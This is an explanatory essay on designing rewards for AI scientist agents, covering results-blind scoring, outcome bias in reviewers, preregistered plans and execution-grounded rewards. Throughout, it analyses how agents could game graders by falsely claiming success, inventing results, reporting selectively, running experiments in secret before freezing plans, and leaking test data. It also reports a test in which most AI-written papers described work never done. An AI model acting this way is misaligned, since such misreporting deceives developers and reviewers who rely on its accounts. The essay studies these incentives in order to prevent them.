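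A reward is *report-blind* if the score for a given plan doesn't depend on whether the paper reports a favourable result. Two papers that carry out the same plan equally well should then get the same score on average, even if the idea worked in only one of them. Changing only the reported result in a paper and scoring it again would test this.

A reward is *success-neutral* if the agent has nothing to gain from its idea working. A developer could test this by comparing the reward the agent receives after a success with the reward it receives after a failure. Both depend on what the agent chooses to write, so success-neutrality depends on the agent as well as the reviewer.

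A reviewer that reads only the paper can't see the measured results, but it may still see the reported results and favour successful ones. Not seeing the measurements is also a weakness, because the reviewer can't penalise a false report of them. This is why the papers in *BadScientist* could pass review without any experiments.

Report-blindness is more useful than success-neutrality. A report-blind reward is the same whether the agent reports success or failure, so the agent gains nothing from succeeding, and the reward is also success-neutral. But a success-neutral reward that isn't report-blind may reward the agent for lying about its results.

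### The honest agent picks the weaker plan

Suppose a reviewer scores papers by this invented rule, in which plan quality runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=3+2\times\text{plan quality}+2\ \text{(if the paper reports a positive result)}$$

An agent can choose between two plans. Plan A is a careful test of an ambitious idea that will probably fail. Plan B is a loose test of something that will almost certainly appear to work.

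| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 90% |
| Score for reporting a failure | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Score for reporting a success | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Average score if the agent is honest | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Average score if it always claims success | 6.8 | 5.8 |

An honest agent expects 5.2 points from plan A (4.8 plus a 20% chance of the 2-point bonus) and 5.6 from plan B (3.8 plus a 90% chance of the bonus). It therefore picks plan B, even though the reviewer would score plan A one point higher whenever the two papers reported the same kind of result.

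Plan A earns one point more for quality, but plan B is 70 percentage points more likely to earn the bonus. Plan B therefore has the higher expected reward when the bonus is above about 1.43 points, because 0.7 times the bonus is then more than one point.

An agent that always claims success gets a reward of 6.8 from plan A and 5.8 from plan B, so it picks the better plan. Its reward no longer depends on what happened in the experiment, which makes the reward success-neutral. But its papers are worthless as evidence, because it would have reported success whatever the result. CycleResearcher was in a similar position during training, since it had no measured results.

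A developer who looked only at the scores would welcome the change from honest to dishonest papers, because the average would rise from 5.6 to 6.8 and the plans would improve too. Training could cause this change without anyone intending it. Whenever an experiment failed, a paper that claimed success anyway would score two points more than an honest one, so training would make such papers more likely.

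### When lying pays

The agent has less reason to lie if someone might catch it. Suppose a check catches a false claim of success with probability *d*. If it does, the agent loses the 2-point bonus and a further penalty of *L* points. Compared with honestly reporting a failure, a false claim gains 2 points with probability 1 − *d* and loses *L* points with probability *d*. Lying therefore pays when

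$$2(1-d)>dL,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d<\frac{2}{2+L}$$

With a penalty of 2 points, lying raises an agent's expected reward unless the check catches at least half of all false claims. If the check catches only 5%, the penalty would have to be at least 38 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. Even giving a caught paper the lowest possible score would take only 3.8 points from an agent with plan A, and lying would still raise its expected reward if the check caught fewer than about 34% of false claims. To deter lies that are rarely caught, a developer would have to take away more than one paper's score, for example by cancelling the agent's rewards for many other papers.

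The condition assumes that the check never accuses an honest agent. If it wrongly flags an honest report of failure with probability *f*, and the agent then pays the same penalty, lying pays when

$$2(1-d)>(d-f)L$$

A check that flags honest and dishonest papers equally often can't deter lying, however large the penalty. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological failures in finished projects. Given only the paper, it was 51% accurate, so it flagged faulty projects only two percentage points more often than sound ones. If it caught half the lies, the penalty would need to be 50 points to deter lying. Given the code and logs as well, it caught 78% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones, so a penalty of one point would be enough. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study tested for problems such as leaked test data rather than invented successes.

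Luo and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the code and logs for this reason. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) goes further and proposes that the journal or conference use the author's code and other files to generate the text that reviewers read. The author can correct the underlying material or submit a rebuttal, but can't rewrite the text to hide a limitation. For an AI scientist agent, this would keep the reported result much closer to the measured one.

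But catching lies makes the reward less success-neutral, because a real success becomes valuable again when the agent can't safely invent one. The table shows the agent's expected reward if the penalty is 2 points and the check has no false positives.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Best average score from plan A | Best average score from plan B | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.80 | 5.80 | Plan A, always claiming success |
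| 20% | 6.16 | 5.72 | Plan A, always claiming success |
| 40% | 5.52 | 5.64 | Plan B, always claiming success |
| 60% | 5.20 | 5.60 | Plan B, reporting honestly |

The agent switches to the weaker plan when detection reaches about 36% and becomes honest at 50%. Its papers are then trustworthy, but it still chooses projects for their chance of success. To change that too, the developer has to reduce the bonus. Reviewers may reduce it themselves if that is part of their criteria, as perhaps happened at the workshop on negative results where one of the papers by Lu and colleagues scored well.

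If success earned no bonus, an agent would have no reason to report a failure as a success. It could still invent results to avoid running the experiment, so the developer would need to check that the experiment took place.

### Results as evidence of sound work

Removing the bonus entirely could also discard information. Suppose half of all studies are sound, and sound studies succeed 50% of the time while unsound ones succeed 20% of the time. Out of 200 studies, 50 sound ones and 20 unsound ones would succeed. A success therefore raises the chance that a study is sound from 50% to 71%, and a failure lowers it to 38%. A reviewer who can't inspect the code would be right to take the result into account.

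*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) explains when such an inference is legitimate. A decision can be good and still turn out badly, so the outcome has no direct bearing on its quality. But the decision maker may have known things the judge doesn't, and the outcome can be a clue to them. The paper adds that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive judges about what they knew.

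An AI scientist agent often knows more than its reviewer because it has seen the failed runs, the bugs and the settings it tried. But the reviewer learns an experiment's outcome only from the agent, whereas a judge in Baron and Hershey's surgery examples can learn whether the patient survived without relying on the surgeon's account. If the agent has a motive to deceive, the reported outcome is no more reliable than the rest of the paper.

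Selective reporting can destroy this evidence even if every reported number is true. Suppose agents with sound studies report their first run, while agents with unsound studies keep trying and report any success they get. With three attempts, an unsound study has a 49% chance of producing a success, so a reported success is almost no evidence of soundness. With ten attempts, the chance is 89%, and a reported success lowers the probability that the study is sound from 50% to 36%. A reviewer who still treated success as a good sign would then favour unsound studies.

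*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) points out that developers can also be selective with whole papers, by submitting many generated papers to blind review and announcing only the acceptances. An acceptance is then weak evidence of how reliably the system produces good research.

Even without repeated attempts, success may be a sign of careless work. A bug that breaks a new method makes success less likely, but leaked test data or a poorly tuned baseline makes it more likely. In Smaldino and McElreath's model of scientific labs, a careful lab gets positive results in 12.5% of its studies and a more careless one in 26%. If a study is equally likely to come from either lab, a positive result lowers the chance that it came from the careful one from 50% to 32%. A reviewer would need to know which kinds of mistake are common before deciding how to adjust for a success.

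There is a stronger reason to let reviewers read the results, which is that they can't check the conclusions otherwise. In some of the papers that Dycke and Gurevych altered, the results no longer supported the conclusions, which only a reviewer who compared the two could notice. (The automated reviewers they tested mostly failed to react to such changes, so access to the results isn't sufficient.)

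A reviewer could check conclusions without favoring success by giving full marks to any conclusion that fits the evidence, including the conclusion that the method didn't help. The score would be results-blind in this sense, even though the reviewer would have to read the results to assign it. The second stage of a registered report works on much the same principle. In practice, it is hard to get a grader to use the results to check the conclusions without letting them affect its other judgments.

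### Telling a grader to ignore the results

People find it difficult to ignore the outcome when judging a decision, even when they agree that they should. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with an operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70 but had an 8% chance of killing him. Each student read one version in which he recovered and another in which he died, at different points in the questionnaire. Both versions described the same risks, and the instructions reminded the students to judge the quality of the thinking.

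Across all the cases, decisions scored 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave significantly higher ratings after good outcomes. Four students said they hadn't taken the outcome into account, but all four had rated successful decisions higher on average.

Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. To deal with this, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles and told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome. In 60% of the comparisons, participants rated the same bet higher when it won, and in 12% they rated it lower.

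Their final experiment shows how a preference for success can favour the worse decision maker. Each participant imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards. A red card would win $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the mystery deck. In the most revealing condition, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck was poor, but not after a red card. Even so, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again when the student won both draws, compared with only 3 of 29 when the student lost both.

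These experiments used small samples of students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first one with 692 people recruited online and a preregistered plan, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Experience doesn't seem to reduce the penalty for null results either. In the study of economists by Chopra and colleagues, the penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students. It didn't shrink when the economists also read that experts had predicted a null result. A null result lowered the expected chance of publication by 3.7 percentage points more when the description gave a p-value, which draws attention to statistical significance, than when it gave a standard error.

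NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), a conference tutorial, lists positive-outcome bias among the biases that can remain even when authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

Language models may have learned the same bias. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, lists a preference for positive outcomes among the biases that models inherit from their training data. This is a plausible explanation, not a measurement of how strongly automated reviewers prefer successes.

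The evidence on whether language models can ignore something when told to is mixed and mostly indirect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies models that grade a piece of work after seeing an earlier score for it. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence in the one setting where the paper tested them. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning before grading made a model more resistant to every bias tested, including preferences for longer answers and for majority opinions. An experimental result is harder to ignore than an answer's length because it is relevant to some of the reviewer's other tasks.

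*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a design that would suit this problem. It separates the estimates models make before they know an outcome from those they make afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore it. A developer could have a reviewer score a plan before seeing the results, then again after reading them, with and without the instruction. If the instruction worked, the plan's average score with it would be the same as before the reviewer saw the results.

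A developer can't tell from the reviews whether an idea's success affected its score, because the grader may not mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language-model judges favoured answers labelled as recent or written by an expert, but almost never mentioned these labels in their explanations. Similarly, in Baron and Hershey's card experiment, only one of the participants whose willingness showed the bias gave the outcome as a reason.

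### Scoring the methods separately

Another option is to ask for a separate methods score and use only that as the reward. The antibiotic trial by Emerson and colleagues suggests that this fails if the reviewer has already read the results. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, identical methods sections averaged 8.24 points in the manuscript with a positive result and 7.53 in the one that found no difference.

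The reviewers also found fewer of the five planted errors in the positive version (0.41 on average) than in the other (0.85). They may have searched less carefully when they liked the result. If so, telling them to ignore the result when choosing a score would come too late, because they would already have missed some reasons to lower it.

Mahoney's earlier experiment had a similar result. He planted a contradiction in his manuscript and made it look accidental. About 31% of referees noticed it when the results were positive and 71% when they were negative. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, warns against relying on the exact figures, because Mahoney divided only 67 reviews among five versions of the paper and referees who read the same version often disagreed. The trial by Emerson and colleagues is better evidence because it had about three times as many reviewers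 and only two versions.

Other studies find smaller effects. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, added a made-up abstract to the real submissions to a 2015 psychology conference and randomly varied whether its main result was statistically significant. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that the 127 reviewers scored the significant version about one point higher out of 10 (p = 0.039). Elson and colleagues called the bias small and thought it unlikely to have noticeably affected which submissions the conference accepted. The reviewers may have been unusually alert to publication bias, but they had only a 300-word abstract to judge.

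*Publication bias in editorial decision making* examined real editorial decisions and found no statistically significant preference for positive results among submitted manuscripts. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). The data are consistent with no bias or with a fairly large one. Authors had also chosen what to submit, so the negative studies that reached the journal may have been unusually good.

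A reviewer's small preference for successful results hardly matters to a conference, where it affects an author only a few times a year, but it could matter more in a training reward. If the bonus for success were one point instead of two, the honest agent in the earlier example would choose plan A, because it would expect 5.0 points from A and 4.7 from B. But a false claim of success would still earn an extra point whenever nobody caught it, and an agent in training would have thousands of chances to learn this.

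The separate scores a language model gives a paper don't always measure different things. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews written entirely by language models with human reviews of the same papers. Like their overall ratings, the models' soundness, presentation and contribution scores were generous for papers of every quality and barely higher for the better ones. If a favourable result raises the overall rating, it could easily raise the soundness score too.

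Researchers who study the marking of school essays call this kind of spillover between traits a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 language models by checking whether a model's scores for different traits were still correlated after allowing for the essay's general quality and the model's severity. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. The study also found that these figures depend heavily on the method of calculation, so a developer would have to measure the effect on research papers instead of using the essay figures.

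It would be safer to give the methods to a second grader that never sees the results. One of Mahoney's five groups received a manuscript without results. The results can't influence the second grader unless the text gives clues about them. A methods section written after the experiment often contains such clues, for example when it describes extra tests that make sense only if the method worked.

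Under a methods-only reward, the agent gains nothing by reporting a failure as a success, but it could still lie about its methods. It could claim to have run ten random seeds when it ran one, or to have tuned a baseline that it left on the default settings. The same condition determines when these lies are worthwhile, except that the bonus now comes from better-sounding methods. Claims about methods may be easier to check than claims about performance, because the code and logs should show how many runs there were.

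### Is a results-blind reward well defined here?

The term "results-blind" arguably makes little sense for an agent that reports its own results. If the paper is fixed, a reviewer that sees only the paper is blind to the measured result by construction, so calling it blind doesn't help a developer. If the paper can vary, the effect of a measured result depends on how the agent reports it. The same scoring rule gave the honest agent up to two extra points for a success and the dishonest agent none. An agent might start training honest and end it dishonest, which would change the reward from an outcome reward to a success-neutral one even though the reviewer stayed the same.

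Holding the plan fixed is also difficult. Boudreau argues that the features of a submission come in bundles, so researchers can't vary one without changing others. This is especially true of AI scientist agents that choose each experiment after seeing the last result. By the end, a successful version and a failed version of a study may not share a single plan. The question of how the reviewer would have scored "the same study" with the opposite result may then have no clear answer.

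The opposing view is that the term "results-blind" is clear if the grader never receives the results. Suppose the grader scores a complete plan before the experiment starts, and nobody changes the score afterwards. The result can't affect the reward, whether the agent reports it honestly, exaggerates it or makes it up. The reward is report-blind and success-neutral for every agent, and nobody needs to guess how a reviewer would have reacted to a different paper. Chopra and colleagues see their findings as support for reviewing studies before the results are known.

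The objection is right about success-neutrality when the grader reads finished papers. A developer can't establish success-neutrality by examining the reviewer alone, and a reward may be success-neutral only because the agent lies. But report-blindness is still a usable concept for short studies with a fixed plan, where researchers can swap the result and compare the scores. For long, adaptive projects, this comparison becomes less precise the more the agent's later choices depend on its earlier results.

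Withholding the results guarantees more clearly that the reward is results-blind, but the grader can't check the conclusions. Someone has to check them later without judging the plan again. Withholding the results also changes which projects look attractive. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that review after the results lets scientists act on their own hunches and produce findings that surprise their colleagues. When colleagues judge the proposal beforehand, a scientist can't use a surprising result to persuade them.

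The guarantee also covers only the result itself. A grader may still give higher scores to plans it predicts will succeed, so plan B could score higher for its 90% chance of success before anyone runs the experiment.

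## Can a research plan be scored before there are results?

If a grader scores a plan before the experiment starts, the result can't influence the score. Journals already do this with registered reports. *Practical routes to preregistration* calls the format the strongest form of bias control and says that more than 300 journals have adopted it. An AI developer could adapt the format for agents.

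### Scoring the plan first

The agent first submits a research plan. The plan states the question, the method, the datasets, the older methods for comparison and how the agent will tune them, the number of runs, and the measure that will decide the answer. It also states which results would count for the idea and which against it.

A grader then either scores the plan or requests changes, such as more runs or a fairer comparison, and scores the revised version. The developer freezes the plan by storing it and its score where the agent can't edit them. In the human format, authors can then make only minor changes, with an editor's approval.

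Next the agent runs the experiment and writes the paper. Another grader uses the frozen plan, the paper, the code and the logs to check whether the agent followed the plan, reported every planned result and drew conclusions that match the data. The agent may add unplanned analyses if it labels them as exploratory. This grader doesn't consider whether the idea worked. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* describes the equivalent stage of human review as indifferent to the results.

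The simplest reward would be the plan's score if the paper passes this check and zero if it fails. In the earlier example, without the 2-point bonus for success, the careful plan A scores 4.8 and the loose plan B scores 3.8. The agent picks plan A, and if the idea fails, reporting it as a success would not raise the reward.

This works only if honest papers are as likely to pass the final check when the idea failed as when it worked. Suppose they pass 95% of the time after a success and 85% after a failure, perhaps because the grader looks harder for mistakes in those papers, as human referees may have done in the antibiotic trial. Plan A would then earn an average of 4.56 points after a success and 4.08 after a failure, a bonus of about half a point for success. A developer could measure this bonus by swapping the results in finished papers and comparing the pass rates.

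### What the agent could still exploit

Under this scheme, an agent can't raise its plan's score by reporting the best of ten runs, switching to a more flattering measure or describing a failure as a success, and it could lose its reward for doing any of these. Rewriting the discussion doesn't help either, because nobody scores its persuasiveness.

Agents may still depart from their plans, as human researchers often do. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials published outcomes completely consistent with what the researchers had registered. In a set of psychology experiments with public plans, about 40% of published reports left out at least one experimental condition and about 70% left out at least one outcome measure. The omitted measures were much more likely to have negative results. Departures are easier to spot in registered reports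 because reviewers assess the plan and then the finished paper.

Current AI systems also misreport what they did. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on a Carnegie Mellon University test that gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the system hadn't done. Figures in some papers also contradicted the system's logs, which a grader with only the paper couldn't have noticed. The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge would therefore sometimes reward dishonest papers and reject honest ones.

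An agent could run the experiment before submitting the plan. Registered reports forbid this. According to *Registered reports in forensic science*, authors who use existing data must submit their plan before they look at the data. A psychologist who wanted to cheat would have to recruit participants in secret, whereas an AI agent might need only a few minutes of computing time. Many machine learning experiments also use public datasets, and the agent's model may have learned published results on them during training.

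How much a secret run helps the agent depends on what the agent can carry over from it. In the earlier example, a useless change to a training method shows a gain of about 1.5 percentage points in the best of ten runs, by luck. If the agent chooses the random seed, it can write the lucky seed into its plan and correctly predict the gain. If the developer chooses new seeds and new test data after freezing the plan, the expected gain is zero. A secret run then helps the agent predict the result only if the effect is real, much like a pilot study. Pilot studies are legitimate, but the agent should have to disclose them.

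A developer could also withhold computing time until the plan is frozen. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes preregistering a study for the next language model, which works similarly because nobody can run an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet.

The agent also has little reason to do the experiment well once its plan has been scored. If a bug stops the new method from working, the agent can honestly report that the method failed and still collect the full reward. The plan should therefore include a positive control, a test with a known result. If the agent's code can't reproduce a well-established gain, its failure to find a new one is weak evidence against the new method.

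An agent can write 100 plans far more quickly than 100 papers, so selecting the one with the highest score also takes less work. As with finished papers, a grader that wasn't used in the selection should score the chosen plan.

Frozen plans also work poorly for exploratory research, in which an agent decides what to run next after seeing the last result. The developer could split such a project into stages and score a new plan for each, but later plans would have to mention earlier results, so the grader would again be reading results while judging methods.

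### What registered reports have changed

Evidence from human researchers suggests that reviewing plans first leads them to publish many more results that don't support their hypotheses. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The margin of error on the 44% is about 12 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

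Differences between the studies might explain some of the difference in results. Researchers chose which format to use, and they may prefer a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis. This is especially likely for replications, since people often repeat a study because they suspect its finding is wrong. All 15 reports in an early set described in *Registered Reports* were replications. Scheel and colleagues are suitably cautious in calling a reduction in publication bias or false positives a plausible factor.

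*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites another count, in which 60% of registered reports had null results, about five times the rate in ordinary papers. This agrees with Scheel and colleagues' finding, but here too the researchers had chosen their format.

Publishing more failures doesn't by itself mean the studies are better. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) tested quality more directly by asking 353 researchers to review pairs of psychology and neuroscience papers on similar topics, drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. The reviewers rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis and higher for overall quality, but saw no difference in novelty or creativity. On eight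 of the 19 criteria, they gave their ratings before learning the results, so outcome bias can't have affected those ratings.

The comparison can't show that the format caused the improvement, because careful researchers may be more likely to choose it. In about half of the pairs, the two papers appeared in the same journal or had the same lead or corresponding author, which only partly deals with this problem. Registered reports also receive expert advice on their design before the study begins. If that advice produced most of the improvement, an agent would benefit only if the automated grader's advice was good. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) built a database of registered reports and ordinary papers closely matched to them, because there was still relatively little evidence that the format was working as intended.

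### A predicted outcome in place of the actual one

The main objection to scoring plans is that a grader partly predicts whether they will work. If it gives higher scores to plans it predicts will succeed, the reward depends on a predicted outcome instead of the actual one.

Suppose the grader estimates each plan's chance of success and adds 2 points multiplied by that estimate to the plan's score. The true chance is 20% for plan A and 90% for plan B. The table shows how the scores depend on how good the grader's forecasts are.

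| Grader's forecast of success (A, B) | Score for plan A | Score for plan B | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 4.8 | 3.8 | A |
| Accurate (20%, 90%) | 5.2 | 5.6 | B |
| Right direction, too cautious (35%, 70%) | 5.5 | 5.2 | A |
| The same for every plan (50%, 50%) | 5.8 | 4.8 | A |

If the forecasts are accurate, the reward for each plan equals the average reward an honest agent would have received from it if rewarded for actual success. Scoring the plan first therefore removes the agent's motive to lie about the result, but the agent still picks the weaker plan because it still prefers safe projects.

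A worse forecaster would lead the agent back to plan A. Bad forecasts are also easier to manipulate, because the agent can raise them by writing confidently or by mentioning only the pilot runs that went well. The agent then has an incentive to exaggerate the case for doing the study instead of the results.

A grader could use its forecast differently and favour plans whose outcome is uncertain, since an experiment teaches little when its result is easy to predict. Information theory measures the information gained from a result in bits. A test with two possible outcomes provides at most 0.47 bits when the chance of success is 90%, 0.72 bits when it is 20%, and 1 bit when it is 50%. By this measure, plan A is the better choice. The grader would still have to judge whether the question matters, because a coin flip also provides 1 bit.

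Reviewers of registered reports don't seem to approve only safe projects. Scheel and colleagues found that results supported 44% of the hypotheses they counted, and the share would probably have been higher if reviewers had approved only safe projects and could forecast well. These reviewers either give little weight to the chance of success or predict it poorly.

### How well language models judge plans

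An automated grader also has to tell good plans from bad ones, and some models hardly can. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests models on 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. Experts judged the soundness of some of these from the proposal alone. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised all the proposals the experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. It approved almost everything, so its approval would be nearly useless as a reward.

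With a more aggressive prompt, the same model caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and still recognised 74.4% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, so the prompt made it better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, as well as stricter. Newer models may do better.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested recent models on proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

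Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the label on 77% of these pairs. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60%.

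These were the clearer cases. When two plans are close in quality, even experts may agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, and it isn't obvious what an automated grader should match.

The 60% may also be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

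A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A developer could give a grader much more time for each plan. Fable 5 improved with more effort, which suggests this might help some models.

Some of the models' mistakes would be especially harmful in training. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. For the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

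Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but these pairs are the most relevant to training, where an agent typically writes several plans for one question and learns from the differences in their scores. An agent trained with such a grader could learn to echo the question instead of designing a better study.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, not the ability to predict results, because nobody carried out the proposed studies. But the experts' preferences include forecasts. In their recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about empirical questions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% came from different views about importance, tractability and novelty.

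*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared the scores of research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. The scores of AI-written ideas fell further than those of human-written ideas. An agent trained on plan scores might therefore learn to produce ideas that reviewers rate highly as proposals but not after someone carries them out.

The fall doesn't show how much of the original score was a mistake. Carrying out an idea can expose a flaw that nobody could have seen in the plan. The later reviewers could also read the results, so they may have marked down good studies because the idea hadn't worked, even if the plan had deserved its original score.

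### Removing the sales pitch

A developer can at least try to stop a plan's wording from affecting its score. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try this in a system that trains a small language model to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. Two PhD students and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, which five models had written in response to 400 real research requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict each rater's ratings.

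The small model then writes eight ideas for each request. Another language model rewrites every idea in plain, restrained language. It removes hype and unsupported certainty but has instructions to leave the scientific content alone. The reward model scores only this neutral version. A separate judge reads the original and gives it 0 to 4 points on each of five qualities: faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is

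$$R=s_{\text{taste}}-\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-q_d}{4}-p_{\text{format}}-p_{\text{length}}$$

Here *s*<sub>taste</sub> is the reward model's score and *q<sub>d</sub>* is the judge's score for quality *d*. The last two terms penalise the wrong format and excessive length.

The faithfulness penalty applies when an idea misrepresents earlier research or states an expected outcome as an established result. For example, the idea generator that Kale and colleagues trained claimed "state-of-the-art" performance for a face detector that had not been built. Under the judge's rubric, an idea with invented results would get 1 point out of 4 for faithfulness and lose 0.75 points of reward. An invented result could still increase the total reward if it made an idea much more attractive, since the average taste score for the three language-model raters rose by between 0.57 and 1.13 points during training.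 The rewriter might not remove the invented result, because it has to preserve the content.

Gu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and had one of the raters, GPT-5.6 Terra, compare the resulting ideas with the full system's. It chose the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 pairs when the quality judge was removed, and in 45 of 76 when neutral rewriting was removed. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about one time in seven, so the benefit of rewriting remains uncertain. The quality judge's penalties clearly mattered more, at least to this rater.

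Even with neutral wording, the score includes a forecast of how well the idea will work. The language-model raters gave each idea seven scores, including one for expected effectiveness, and the reward model adds up its predictions of all seven. Because it predicts each score separately, a developer who wanted a results-blind reward could leave out the effectiveness score. The other scores might still reflect the rater's expectations, and the PhD students gave only an overall rating, so a developer couldn't remove the forecast from theirs.

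The students' ratings also show that one grader's preferences can be a poor guide to another's. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings put pairs of ideas in a student's preferred order only 46% to 67% of the time. Models trained on the student's own ratings did so 77% of the time for one student and 80% for the other, although Gu and colleagues chose the final version of each model partly by its accuracy on the same test ideas.

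When the students compared ideas from their own trained models with ideas from GPT-4.1, one preferred the trained model in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Either result could easily be due to chance. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies.

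## Does measuring the results directly solve the problem?

Scoring plans keeps the result out of the reward, but the developer then relies on a grader's opinion of work that nobody has done yet. The opposite remedy is to base the reward on the measured result. The agent proposes a method, and a program that the agent can't alter runs the experiment and measures the result. Nobody scores the paper, so the agent gains nothing by describing a failure as a success.

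### Running the ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests research ideas by running them as experiments. One language model writes ideas in ordinary prose. For each idea, a language model then drafts ten sets of changes to existing code, with up to two rounds of corrections, and the system uses the first draft that can be applied to the code. It then finds available computer chips, runs the experiment and returns the result.

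The ideas addressed two problems. The first was to train a small language model to predict text as well as possible in 25 minutes. The reward was 1 divided by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The second was to improve on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers and training reinforces those that score above their average. Here the reward was a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of maths problems.

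A measured reward is only as trustworthy as the program that measures it. During development, several ideas gave the text model access to the words it was supposed to predict, the same kind of leak that Lu and colleagues found in The AI Scientist's experiments. In response, Si and colleagues kept the evaluation settings fixed and made the final test reveal the text one token at a time. They also kept the maths scoring code where the system couldn't edit it.

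They first used the results to guide an evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model's weights. After an initial batch, half of the new ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and the other half had to differ from earlier ideas. Later rounds shifted towards combining earlier ideas. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

| Problem | Starting method | Best found by search | Best human result |
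|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the text model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human maths result comes from a student on a Stanford course, and the human training time comes from a public leaderboard where experts compete. The search therefore matched a good student but was far behind the experts.

Luck probably inflates the maths figure a little, because it is the highest accuracy reached at any point during training, for the best of about 500 ideas. Luck can't explain a gain of 21 percentage points, but it could easily explain the 0.6-point lead over the student. Si and colleagues also didn't test whether the winning ideas work on other datasets or at a larger scale.

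### Why training raised the average idea but not the best one

Si and colleagues then used the same rewards to train the model Qwen3-30B to write better ideas. It wrote 256 ideas at a time for the maths problem and 128 for the text problem. An idea earned a reward of zero if its code failed to run.

On the maths problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best reward in each round went up and down with no clear trend. On the text problem, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246, and the best reward again did not improve.

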